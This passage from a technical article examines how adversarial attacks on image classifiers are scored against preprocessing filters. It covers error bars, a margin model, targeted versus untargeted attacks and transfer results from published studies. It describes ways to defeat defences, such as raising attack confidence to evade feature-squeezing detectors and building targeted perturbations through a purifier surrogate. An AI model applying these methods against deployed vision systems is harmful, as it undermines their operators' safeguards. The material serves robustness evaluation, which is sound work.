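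A tester also has to specify whether "initially correct" means correct with or without the filter. In their longer study, Xu and colleagues attacked only images that the classifier had labelled correctly without the filter. On ImageNet, 2×2 smoothing gave 85% accuracy under the targeted CW L0 attack but 65.4% on clean images. The clean score includes images that the unfiltered classifier gets wrong, and the attacked score leaves them out, so the difference doesn't mean that smoothing works better on attacked images.

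Failed attacks also belong in the count. When a minimal-distortion attack fails because it needs more than the allowed budget, Dong and colleagues score the original image rather than drop the case.

### How much 100 images can show

A different sample of test images would give a slightly different accuracy. The usual standard error for a proportion p measured on n images, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing beside every score, is

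SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and an approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 · SE. With 100 images, this can be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models, but the arithmetic is the same for any set of right and wrong answers. At n = 100, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It also shrinks to nothing when every answer is right. They recommend the Wilson interval, among others:

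[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 100 correct images out of 100, it runs from 96.3% to 100%.

In the longer study of filters, smoothed accuracy on 100 ImageNet photos was 72% (95% Wilson interval 62.5% to 79.9%) under DeepFool, an untargeted attack, and 81% (72.2% to 87.5%) under a targeted L2 version of CW. If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 6.0 points. The 95% interval for the 9-point gap would then run from about −3 to 21 points, so we could not tell which underlying accuracy was higher.

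But the attacks started from the same photos, so the tester can compare them photo by photo. Miller and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend this because it usually reduces the uncertainty without extra testing. Photos with the same result under both attacks don't show which attack is more effective. Let b be the number of photos classified correctly only under CW and c the number classified correctly only under DeepFool, so b − c = 9. If the attacks were equally effective, each of these b + c photos would be equally likely to count towards b or c.

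Under the exact form of McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as b = 13 and c = 4 has a 4.9% probability of occurring by chance. For b = 19 and c = 10, the probability is 14%. Readers cannot run this test from the published percentages, which give b − c but not b and c separately.

With 1,000 images, the unpaired interval for a difference is narrower, but most gaps in the short note are still too small to interpret. The 1.0-point gap between targeted and untargeted L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 has a margin of ±4.1 points. Only the L0 gap on MNIST is clear, at 5.9 ± 3.6 points. Under either L0 attack on CIFAR-10, filtered accuracy is not clearly below clean accuracy with the filter.

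Running more attacks on the same images doesn't enlarge the sample the way adding images does. Nine targeted attacks on each of 100 images give 900 results, but an image that is easy to push into "cat" may also be easy to push into "dog". Miller treats related questions as a cluster and found that this made the standard error up to three times larger. With a random filter, the standard error should likewise be calculated across images, after averaging the repeated runs for each image. None of these intervals account for the error from a weak attack, which will overestimate robustness even when a large number of images makes the estimate precise.

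### The minimum table

A report needs results on clean and attacked images, both with and without the filter, and separate rows for targeted and untargeted attacks. The caption should state how the tester chose the images and targets, whether the attack included the filter, and the attack's norm, budget and other settings. If the attack has no fixed budget, the caption should give the mean or median distortion instead.

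Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. The averages alone give only a range for this share. With 67.2% accuracy under one attack and 68.2% under the other, anywhere from 35.4% to 67.2% of images could survive both. Releasing the correct label, target and prediction for every image in every condition lets readers calculate this share, run a paired test and change the denominator.

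The table below uses the CIFAR-10 results for the L2 attack, with Wilson intervals added. The short note does not split the clean errors into target-class and other-class errors, but a new report should.

| Images | Filter | Number | Correct (95% interval) | Target class | Other wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 1,000 | 78.3% (75.6–80.7) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Clean | Yes | 1,000 | 73.0% (70.2–75.7) | Not reported | Not reported |
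| Untargeted attack | No | 1,000 | 0% (0–0.4) | No target | 100% |
| Untargeted attack | Yes | 1,000 | 68.2% (65.2–71.0) | No target | 31.8% |
| Targeted attack | No | 1,000 | 0% (0–0.4) | 100% | 0% |
| Targeted attack | Yes | 1,000 | 67.2% (64.2–70.0) | 3.3% | 29.5% |

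## Why a filter undoes some attacks and not others

A filter-unaware attack shifts the scores of the bare classifier, and the filter then removes part of that shift. The classifier labels the photo correctly again if the remaining shift is too small to keep a wrong class ahead. The outcome therefore depends on how far ahead the correct class was before the attack, how much the attack shifted the scores, and how much of that shift the filter removes.

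### A simple model

Let m be the clean photo's margin over some wrong class, and let Δ be the amount by which the attack reduces that margin. On the bare classifier, the wrong class overtakes the correct one if Δ > m. Now suppose the filter keeps a fraction s of the attack's effect and does nothing else. The wrong class then stays ahead only if

sΔ > m

A classifier might score a husky photo 1 point higher for "husky" than for "malamute", the runner-up, and 4 points higher than for "red fox", the target. An untargeted attack pushes the photo towards "malamute", the nearest wrong label. A targeted attack pushes it towards "red fox", partly by lowering the "husky" score. This also narrows the gap with "malamute", say 0.3 times as much as the gap with "red fox".

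A fixed-budget attack achieves Δ = 6 on whichever class it pushes towards. A minimal-distortion attack stops as soon as it succeeds, which is at Δ = 1.1 for "malamute" and Δ = 4.3 for "red fox". The attack needs 4.3 for "red fox" because the push also raises the score for "malamute", which the score for "red fox" must exceed too.

| Case | Untargeted attack after filtering | Targeted attack after filtering |
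|---|---|---|
| (a) Fixed budget, s = 0.4 | Malamute 2.4 against 1: still wrong | Fox 2.4 against 4, malamute 0.72 against 1: correct |
| (b) Minimal distortion, s = 0.4 | Malamute 0.44 against 1: correct | Fox 1.72 against 4, malamute 0.52 against 1: correct |
| (c) Minimal distortion, s = 0.85 | Malamute 0.94 against 1: correct | Fox 3.66 against 4, malamute 1.10 against 1: labelled "malamute" |

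In case (a), the filter reduces each attack's margin by 3.6. The untargeted attack still works because its margin was 5, but the targeted attack fails because its margin was only 2. In case (b), both margins are small, so a moderately strong filter undoes both attacks.

In case (c), a weaker filter undoes the untargeted attack and stops the targeted attack from producing "red fox". But the targeted attack had to make a much larger change, and enough of it remains that the classifier still ranks "malamute" first. Accuracy is therefore lower under the targeted attack, even though that attack's targeted success rate is zero.

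Under the fixed-budget attack, the photo stays misclassified after filtering if s is above 0.17 for the untargeted goal or above 0.56 for the targeted one. Under the minimal-distortion attack, the thresholds are 0.91 for the untargeted goal and 0.78 for the targeted one. Whether the targeted or untargeted goal leaves higher accuracy after filtering therefore depends on the type of attack.

### How well the model fits real filters

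Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) provide some support for the model in *The Odds are Odd*. They tracked the difference between two logits, which is the margin with its sign reversed. As they moved an image along an attack's perturbation, the difference changed at a nearly constant rate over the relevant range, so half the perturbation had roughly half the effect. Adding random noise to an attacked image moved the difference part of the way back towards the correct class.

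However, real filters are not linear, and s depends on the perturbation as well as the filter. Rounding, for example, erases some changes and enlarges others. Xu and colleagues found that rounding MNIST digits to black and white restored accuracy to 87% under BIM, which changed pixels by up to 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1. It restored accuracy to only 66% under the L2 version of CW aimed at the least likely class, whose largest pixel change averaged 0.734. BIM, the fixed-budget attack, was easier to undo because rounding erased most of its changes.

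Random noise fits the model less well than blurring does. In a linear classifier, noise that averages zero leaves the average margin unchanged, so s would be 1 and the noise would only add random variation. Noise can restore an attacked image's correct label because real networks are nonlinear. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) reports that the measured curvature was about ten times larger around attacked CIFAR-10 images than around the originals. Small random changes are therefore more likely to change the label of an attacked image than that of an original.

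This effect has limits. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) found that noise had to be considerably stronger than the attack's distortion to move an image completely out of an adversarial region. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that, in its theoretical setting, random noise is very unlikely to restore the correct label. Noise restores labels in several experiments below, so this setting doesn't describe every attack on a trained network.

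The model also leaves out the filter's effect on a clean photo. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests, weak uniform noise (0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1) lowered clean CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.56% to 92.59%, but noise of 0.1 lowered it to 70.67%. A better condition replaces m with the clean photo's margin after filtering. If the filter shrinks that margin from 1 to 0.5, a remaining effect of 0.6 is enough to cause an error.

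### The feature-squeezing results

Xu and colleagues tested their filters against nine attacks on ImageNet, using 100 photos for each. None of the attacks accounted for the filters. In the table below, "confidence" is the average probability that the classifier without a filter gave to its wrong answer.

| Attack | Goal | Confidence | No filter | 4-bit rounding | 2×2 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
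| FGSM | Untargeted | 64.0% | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| BIM | Untargeted | 99.7% | 0% | 4% | 28% |
| DeepFool | Untargeted | 79.6% | 11% | 44% | 72% |
| CW L∞ | Next label | 90.3% | 0% | 66% | 75% |
| CW L∞ | Least likely | 81.4% | 0% | 79% | 81% |
| CW L2 | Next label | 76.3% | 10% | 84% | 81% |
| CW L2 | Least likely | 76.0% | 3% | 82% | 84% |
| CW L0 | Next label | 91.8% | 0% | 38% | 85% |
| CW L0 | Least likely | 80.7% | 0% | 67% | 85% |

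With median smoothing, accuracy averages 41% under the untargeted attacks and 82% under the targeted ones. But all the targeted attacks here are minimal-distortion attacks, while two of the three untargeted ones have a fixed budget.

As with random resizing, filtered accuracy depends heavily on the type of attack. BIM and DeepFool are both untargeted, but their filtered accuracies differ by 44 points. DeepFool and CW both look for a small change, and their filtered accuracies differ by only 3 to 13 points. Most of the apparent effect of the goal (targeted or untargeted) therefore probably comes from the type of attack. Case (a) can't be tested with this table because it has no targeted attack with a fixed budget.

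On ImageNet, smoothing restored 81% accuracy under the L∞ version of CW aimed at the least likely class, but only 28% under BIM. The margin model explains this difference better than perturbation size does. BIM left the classifier 99.7% confident in its wrong answer, so it had probably gone much further past the decision boundary. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM resist their filters because they make larger perturbations, but here BIM changed pixels by at most 0.004, against 0.010 for CW, and its L2 distortion was also smaller.

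The pairs of CW attacks fit the same pattern. In the L∞ and L0 versions, accuracy under 4-bit rounding was much higher when the attack targeted the least likely class than when it targeted the next label, and the attack on the least likely class had also produced the less confident error. In the L2 version, confidence and accuracy were both almost the same for the two targets.

But confidence cannot fully explain the difference. FGSM's errors on ImageNet were the least confident in the table, and smoothing still restored the least accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ version of CW aimed at the next label produced larger changes and more confident errors than BIM (98.2% against 95.3%), but smoothing restored 84% accuracy under CW and 56% under BIM. The filter must have removed more of CW's effect than of BIM's, possibly because CW tunes its perturbation to fine pixel detail, which smoothing destroys.

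Dziedzic and Krishnan found that how much a filter changed the image mattered more than which filter they used. They attacked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with untargeted CW and PGD, both tuned to change the images as little as possible, and then tried rounding, two kinds of compression and random noise as filters. At its best strength, each filter restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet.

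Xu's results match this finding for the L2 version of CW aimed at the next label, where rounding gave 84% and smoothing gave 81%. They don't match it for the L0 version, where rounding gave 38% and smoothing gave 85%, a gap like the one on CIFAR-10. Dziedzic and Krishnan's finding therefore seems reliable only for attacks that spread small changes over much of the image.

### Comparisons that change only the goal

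To isolate the effect of the attack's goal, a tester should run the targeted and untargeted versions of one attack on the same images and put the results through the same filter. The norm, budget, loss function, number of steps, step size and starting point should also match. The tester should also report how well each version works without the filter, because a poorly run attack can look like one that the filter undid.

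The short 2017 note on CW comes close to this for minimal-distortion attacks, and its MNIST results have the same direction as case (c). The closest match for fixed-budget attacks is the print-and-photograph study, in which Kurakin and colleagues ran BIM both untargeted and targeted at the least likely class, with the same budget, step size and number of steps.

They measured the results with a destruction rate, the share of the attack's errors that the transformation corrects. This is the "defense rate" described earlier, limited to images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) instead reports the share of images that the classifier still gives the target label. After JPEG compression, that share was 76% for the paper's own attack and 52.3% for FGSM. It can't be converted into a destruction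 rate, because an image that loses the target label may still be misclassified as another class.

These are the destruction rates for photographed images. Kurakin and colleagues chose the "random" images regardless of the attack's result, and the "confident" ones because the attack had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence.

| Budget ε (of 255) | Untargeted, random | Least likely, random | Untargeted, confident | Least likely, confident |
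|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.7% | 82.1% | 80.8% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 52.4% | 90.3% | 77.5% | 91.9% |
| 8 | 52.1% | 86.3% | 64.7% | 88.9% |
| 16 | 40.4% | 72.2% | 60.0% | 87.5% |

Photographing destroyed a larger share of the targeted attacks than of the untargeted ones in all eight comparisons, as case (a) predicts. On the confident images, a larger budget also helped the untargeted attack more. Its destruction rate fell by about 21 points between the smallest and largest budgets, while the targeted rate fell by about 6. In the model, a larger budget increases Δ for both goals, but the untargeted attack has a smaller margin to get past.

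At ε = 16, the rates for random images are based on roughly 50 untargeted and 75 targeted errors, so the 32-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the comparison is still imperfect because each run used a different sample of images and nobody closely controlled the lighting or camera angle.

The untargeted attack was also surprisingly weak. Before photographing, it left 28.4% of the random images correctly classified, while the targeted attack left only 1.0%. A good untargeted attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much as the targeted one. The images it failed to change to a wrong label were probably those with the largest margins, and the destruction rate leaves them out. If the attack had barely succeeded on them, photographing would probably have corrected many of those errors, so leaving them out likely exaggerates the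 gap in destruction rates. Over all photographed images, accuracy was 49.0% under the untargeted attack and 60.0% under the targeted one. This gap is smaller, but accuracy was also higher under the targeted attack at the other three budgets.

Kurakin and colleagues also applied digital transformations to a fixed set of 1,000 images, which removes differences between samples and between photographs. The targeted attack was again easier to destroy. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the untargeted attack's errors and up to almost 20% of the targeted attack's. Blur, noise and JPEG compression were much more effective and could destroy 80% to 90% of the errors from the iterative attacks. This is the cleanest evidence for case (a) among these experiments, though it still leaves out the images on which each attack failed to fool the classifier.

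Under the model, confident errors should be harder to undo. This held for FGSM at ε = 16, where the destruction rate was 5.1% for confident errors and 12.5% for random images. But for both iterative attacks, contrary to the model, photographing destroyed a larger share of the confident errors than of the errors on random images. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values that a photograph does not preserve. In the model's terms, such attacks would have a larger Δ but a smaller s.

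### Nine targets against one filter

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, also scored both targeted and untargeted attacks. Their defence makes 1,000 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and outputs the label the classifier gives most often. They set the noise as high as they could without losing accuracy on clean validation images. For each of 100 test images, they ran nine targeted attacks on the undefended classifier, one for each wrong class.

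On MNIST, the L2 version of CW reached its target on all 900 attacked images before the defence and on only 0.2% of them after it. These were nine versions each of 100 original images. When Cao and Gong counted an original as lost if any of its nine versions was misclassified, the success rate after the defence was 19%. At most about two of the 900 attacks reached their target, so at least 17 of the 19 lost images must have been misclassified as some other wrong class. This is case (c), where the defence stops nearly every attack from reaching its target but still leaves errors.

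The 0.2% and 19% figures reflect more than the attacker's goal, because the first is an average over nine targets and the second allows the attacker nine attempts per image. A fair comparison would also need the accuracy under each targeted attack.

Dziedzic and Krishnan used a different method, comparing gradients at images attacked with CW, and reached a conclusion similar to case (c). They expect a filter to recover fewer images from a targeted attack than from an untargeted one. They inferred this from how stable the wrong answers were, which is weaker evidence than a count of corrected labels.

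Cao and Gong's results also show that an attack can overshoot by accident. They searched for the smallest budget at which BIM succeeded, which should make it a minimal-distortion attack. On CIFAR-10, targeted BIM and the L∞ version of CW changed pixels by almost the same amount on average (0.008 and 0.007). After the defence, BIM still produced the target label on 29% of images, compared with 2.7% for CW. BIM moved in steps of 1/256, or about 0.004, so its average change was only about two steps. A final step that large could easily have carried an image well past the boundary.

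### Raising the attack's confidence

An attacker can also overshoot on purpose by raising κ, the lead that the CW attack requires for the wrong class. With s = 0.4 in the husky example, the filtered image is still misclassified once κ exceeds 1.5 for the untargeted attack and about 2.8 for the targeted attack. The targeted attack keeps its "red fox" label once κ exceeds 4.5. A filter that looks excellent at κ = 0 can therefore fail against the same attack at a higher κ, even if the attacker knows nothing about the filter.

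Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested this on a detector built from Xu's filters. The detector compares the classifier's probabilities before and after filtering and rejects the image if they differ too much. To get past it, an attack has to cause the intended wrong answer and keep the probabilities similar before and after filtering. This test differs from measuring accuracy behind a filter, but its result also depends on how much of the attack survives filtering.

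Each entry below gives the share of 100 attacks that got past the detector, followed by the mean L2 distortion.

| Dataset | κ | Untargeted | Next label | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% (1.96) | 0% (2.75) | 0% (3.21) |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% (2.47) | 10% (3.42) | 24% (3.98) |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% (3.02) | 67% (3.97) | 91% (4.81) |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% (3.59) | 97% (4.94) | 100% (5.72) |
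| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% (0.27) | 0% (0.37) | 0% (0.45) |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% (0.71) | 51% (0.90) | 6% (1.01) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% (1.42) | 98% (1.95) | 94% (2.13) |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% (2.83) | 100% (4.71) | 100% (4.96) |

Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10, and at that setting the detector stopped every CW attack on MNIST and both targeted ones on CIFAR-10. With κ raised to 70 on CIFAR-10, every attack evaded the detector.

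For a given amount of distortion, attacks with harder goals got through less often on MNIST, as they did on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, with an L2 distortion of about 3.5, the untargeted attack got through 87% of the time and the attack on the next label 10%. With a distortion of about 4, the attack on the next label got through 67% of the time and the one on the least likely class 24%. Comparing attacks at equal κ can give a different order, because harder targets need larger changes to reach the same lead. At κ = 30, the attack on the least likely class was the most successful on MNIST and the least successful on CIFAR-10.

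Cao and Gong's defence was also vulnerable to attacks with higher confidence. With κ at about 20, the targeted L2 attack produced its target label on every MNIST image, with 70% more distortion on average. On CIFAR-10, succeeding on every image took about twice the original distortion. The untargeted version needed a lower κ, partly because it could choose among nine attempts.

They also tried the cruder method of enlarging a finished perturbation without rerunning the attack. On MNIST, doubling the perturbation gave the highest success rate, 64%. Enlarging it further lowered the success rate because images passed through the target class into another one. The roughly constant rate of change in Roth's experiments therefore holds only for a limited distance.

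Dziedzic and Krishnan took an ImageNet photo attacked with untargeted CW, added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise as a defense, and recorded 100 predictions at each level. With weak noise, the classifier kept giving the label the attack had produced. With moderate noise it gave the correct label, and with strong noise it gave an unrelated third label. They call the moderate range the recovery window. On heart recordings, the window ran from an L2 noise size of 0.7 to 1.6.

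As the attack's distortion increased, the range of noise levels that restored the correct label narrowed and then disappeared. A stronger attack takes more noise to undo, but the amount of noise that ruins the clean photo stays the same. Once undoing the attack takes more than that amount, no filter setting restores the label. Testing at a single attack strength can't show how close a filter is to this point, so a tester should raise κ or ε in steps and plot accuracy against distortion separately for targeted and untargeted attacks.

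The steps should stop when the attack starts to change what the picture shows. At κ = 20, some of Cao and Gong's attacked digits were hard for a person to read, including a 4 with target label "0" and a 9 with target label "1". If the picture no longer shows a 9, labelling it "1" is not clearly an error, and counting it as a successful attack makes the filter look weaker than it is.

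## Attacks built on one model and tested on another

A filter-unaware test builds the attack on h but scores it on h(g(x)), which is a different function. It therefore measures transfer, which is how often an attack built on one model also works on another. The model used to build the attack, here h, is called the surrogate.

Most transfer studies use two separately trained networks. In a filter-unaware test, both systems contain the same network h, which usually makes transfer easier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* built untargeted PGD attacks on ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255. Three other networks misclassified an average of 2.8% of the attacked images, while ResNet-50 behind an averaging filter misclassified 31.4%. Some of the errors behind the filter may have occurred without an attack, since accuracy on clean images there was 87.0%.

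*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) points out that several published defences resist transferred attacks but not attackers with full access. Dong and colleagues criticise DeepSec, an earlier testing platform, for evaluating defences with examples made against undefended models, as a filter-unaware test does.

### Why errors transfer more easily than chosen labels

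A perturbation built on one model shifts another model's logits in ways the attacker did not plan. An unplanned rise in a class that is neither the true class nor the target can make an untargeted attack succeed and a targeted one fail.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that, for most images, the gradients of two different ImageNet networks were almost at right angles, so the networks did not share a single best direction of attack. But their decision boundaries were much more alike. Liu and colleagues altered a photo of an anemone fish along two directions, the gradient of the network VGG-16 and a random direction at right angles to it. All five networks stopped giving the correct label at similar distances from the original photo.

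Beyond that boundary, the networks agreed less. Along the gradient, the first wrong label was "orange" for all three ResNets, but further out even the ResNets gave different labels. Each network produced between 9 and 21 labels in the whole plane, so about 98% of the target classes did not appear there. This is only one photo and one plane, but it fits the results of their attacks.

They ran those attacks on 100 images that all five networks classified correctly, and hand-picked target classes far in meaning from the correct ones. They measured distortion as the root mean square change in pixel values on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the range of results on networks the attacker had not used.

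| Attack built on | Goal | Distortion | Result on an unseen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Untargeted | About 23 | 61–95% misclassified |
| One network | Targeted | About 23 | 0–4% given the target label |
| Four networks | Untargeted | About 17 | 94–100% misclassified |
| Four networks | Targeted | About 30 | 11–46% given the target label |

The targeted attacks built on one network always reached the target class on that network. Attacking four networks at once favours perturbations that work on all of them, which made targeted transfer possible, though with much more distortion than the untargeted attack needed. All these changes are large. For comparison, an L∞ limit of 16/255, common in later tests, caps the root mean square change at 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

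Liu and colleagues also submitted the images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. Of the targeted images built on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the correct one, but only 2% received a label close to the target. For the images built on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai used its own list of labels, so the researchers had to judge by eye what counted as close.

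### The 2017 competition

Kurakin and colleagues organised a contest for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference that tested transfer on a large scale. It had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, with 91 final entries, and targeted attacks, with 65. A third track had 107 defences. Each program had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images. An attack's score was its success rate averaged over all images and defences.

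The organisers' best sample attacks scored 0.35 untargeted and 0.20 targeted, while the winning attacks scored 0.78 and 0.40. The winning targeted score looks surprisingly high next to the 0–4% that Liu and colleagues measured between single networks, but the winning team's account may explain it.

The team TsAIL won both attack tracks with a version of BIM with momentum, which makes each step partly continue in the direction of earlier ones. Their untargeted entry attacked eight networks at once to improve transfer. For targeted attacks they observed no transfer, so they aimed at a few public networks that they expected defenders to use. When the budget was below 8/255, they gave two thirds of the weight to one adversarially trained network, and the second-placed defence was built on that network. The 0.40 therefore probably includes many hits on networks that the attackers already had.

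Other teams had similar trouble. FatFingers, third in the targeted track, found that targeted attacks built on one network lowered the accuracy of others but almost never produced the target label. Sangxia Huang, second in both attack tracks, randomly rotated, scaled and skewed the image while computing the untargeted attack, so that the attack would not depend on exact pixel positions. With a budget of 16/255, this attack fooled an unseen ordinary network on 91.7% of images and two unseen adversarially trained ones on 62.8% and 58.1%. The same random transformations made targeted attacks succeed far less often, even on the networks used to build them. The images usually received a wrong label other than the target.

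Each defence's score was its average accuracy over all the targeted and untargeted attacks that ran without failing. About 42% of the attacks entered were targeted, and because these caused fewer errors, including them probably raised the scores. The winning defence, a learned denoiser, averaged 95.3% accuracy but was only 11.8% accurate against its most effective attacker. The best worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from a defence that ranked 24th by average accuracy.

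Filters did well in the contest when combined with adversarial training. Random resizing in front of an adversarially trained network scored 92.4%, while that type of network alone scored 77.3%. A 2×2 median filter in front of several such networks scored 91.2%. Its designer, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, also tested the filter on an ordinary network that the attacker had not used, where it barely changed the number of errors. In the feature-squeezing tests, the same kind of filter had restored a lot of accuracy against attacks built on the network it protected. Perhaps the fine detail that a median filter removes is also the part of an attack that does not transfer to another network, which would leave the filter little to undo.

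### The same filter with full access and with transfer

Dong and colleagues tested 14 defended and two undefended models, half on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet. They ran both targeted and untargeted versions of each attack where the method allowed it, and chose a random target class for each image. Attackers with full access could adapt to the defence, for example by approximating the gradient of a filter that had no usable one. Transfer attackers built their attacks on a different network.

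The table gives exact accuracy figures for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. JPEG compression, the only pure filter in that group, was used to defend an ordinary ResNet-56, which was also tested without a defence.

| Attack | ResNet-56 alone | ResNet-56 with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| FGSM, full access | 21.6% | 31.2% |
| BIM, full access | 0.0% | 3.2% |
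| FGSM, transfer | 72.9% | 62.8% |
| BIM, transfer | 70.3% | 58.9% |

JPEG's accuracy under BIM is 58.9% when the attack is transferred from another model and 3.2% when the attacker has full access. The 58.9% is not evidence that the filter helps, because the undefended network scored 70.3% under the same transferred attack. That attack lowered accuracy by 22.3 points without the filter and 22.0 points with it, so JPEG gave almost no protection against it. The filter also lowered clean accuracy by 11.7 points.

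Dong and colleagues built the attacks on TRADES, an adversarially trained network, rather than on the ResNet-56 behind the filter. The high transfer scores mainly reflect the difference between those two networks. This test was harder for the attacker than a filter-unaware test, which would have built the attacks on the ResNet-56 without its filter. Those attacks would have reduced the unfiltered network's accuracy to 0%, so any recovery would have come from the filter.

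On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues tested JPEG, bit-depth reduction and random resizing against transfer attacks built on a ResNet-152, and plotted accuracy against attack budget. They conclude that filters such as JPEG and bit-depth reduction improve robustness only slightly over an undefended model. BIM with momentum, and a variant that also resizes the image at random while computing the attack, lowered accuracy more than plain BIM on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. They suggest that plain BIM overfits the surrogate more easily when images are large.

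Their targeted results are also plotted as curves, so the comparison in the table doesn't show how often JPEG stopped an attack from producing its target label.

### Targeted attacks that do transfer

Targeted rates in 2016 and 2017 were low partly because the attacks were limited. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* that earlier attacks relied too heavily on the surrogate's decision boundaries, which differ between networks. They instead train a generator, a network that produces perturbations, for each target class. The training pushes the surrogate's outputs for altered images towards its outputs for 1,300 real pictures of the target class, and does the same for rotated, cropped and recoloured copies. The perturbations contain patterns typical of the class, which other networks are more likely to recognise.

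With an L∞ budget of 16/255 and no filter, PGD attacks built on ResNet-50 made DenseNet-121 output the target label on 1.4% of images. The new method reached 81.6%, or 94.4% when trained on four ResNets. Two earlier generator-based attacks reached 72% and 74%, so most of the new method's gain over PGD comes from training a generator. These rates are averages over ten target classes, with nearly 50,000 images for each.

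The random changes that had spoiled Huang's targeted attack helped the attack by Naseer and colleagues. Adding them raised the average success rate of targeted attacks built on ResNet-50 and tested on the network VGG-16 from 63.5% to 78.8%. Huang had about five seconds per image in the contest, while Naseer and colleagues could train each generator on 50,000 images beforehand. Targeted perturbations can evidently survive image changes, but finding them took a different method.

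Naseer and colleagues then defended DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 with four filters that they had not used when building the attack: JPEG at 50% quality, a version of JPEG designed for neural networks, a 5×5 median blur, and NRP, a purifier trained to remove adversarial perturbations. The new attack produced the target label more often than the earlier generators did against all four. Ordinary JPEG was the least effective defence. NRP was the most effective at a perturbation budget of 16/255, but its protection fell quickly as the budget grew, and the median blur was the most effective at 32/255.

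The blur also lowered clean accuracy, from 74.7% to 61.3% on DenseNet-121 and from 74.2% to 53.9% on VGG-19, while NRP left both at about 72%. Part of the blur's apparent resistance may therefore come from images that it made unrecognisable.

Adversarial training was harder to overcome. Against a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of 1/255, even the generators trained on four networks produced the target label on only 1.2% of images at a budget of 16/255. The rate rose to 34.2% at 32/255.

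### Transfer attacks in 2026

*Shared Vulnerabilities* (July 2026) tested seven attacks, six of which were published between 2024 and 2026 and designed to transfer to other models. The researchers built each attack on a single ResNet-50 and tested it on three newer kinds of network without filters. The table shows the average success rates of plain PGD and of OPS, a 2025 attack that had the highest rate in every row.

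| Goal | Budget | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Untargeted | 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Targeted | 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Targeted | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

So targeted transfer from one ordinary network remains difficult for attacks computed image by image. These rates can't be compared directly with Naseer's, because the tested networks differ more from the surrogate and the attacks don't use a generator trained for each target class.

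According to the study, transfer is better measured with small budgets or targeted goals, because an untargeted attack at 16/255 may succeed simply by degrading the picture, even if the two models have no weakness in common. This precaution is sensible when studying why attacks transfer. But if the claim being tested is that no change of 16/255 causes an error, any such error disproves it, whatever the cause.

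The same study then tested transfer between filters. It kept one ResNet-50 as the classifier throughout and placed eight filters in front of it, from simple averaging to recent diffusion purifiers. Some attacks used the bare ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Others used ResNet-50 behind DDIM, a fast diffusion purifier that was not among the eight, and averaged the gradient over five random runs. No attack used any information about the filter under test. The table shows attack success.

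| Filter under test | Untargeted, 4/255: bare surrogate | Untargeted, 4/255: DDIM surrogate | Targeted, 16/255: bare surrogate | Targeted, 16/255: DDIM surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 31.4% | 94.2% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Mean of all eight | 16.5% | 79.5% | 2.4% | 80.9% |

Targeted attacks built on the bare surrogate succeeded 2.4% of the time against the filters. Building them through a different purifier, with the same budget, raised the rate to 80.9%, so the test with the bare surrogate greatly overstated the filters' protection. Untargeted attacks built through DDIM at 16/255 succeeded on every image against all eight filters. The targeted and untargeted columns shouldn't be compared because they use different budgets.

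The researchers attribute this to weaknesses that the filters share. They measured which parts of an image still affected each filter's output after small random changes, and found overlap between every pair of filters. One objection is that the classifier was the same throughout, so the attacker knew everything except the filter. The researchers reply that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, since untargeted success against DiffPure was only 7.4% when the surrogate used the averaging filter instead of DDIM. That answers the objection for a defence that adds a filter to a public network, but an attacker who also has to guess the classifier would probably do worse.

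### What a low targeted success rate can support

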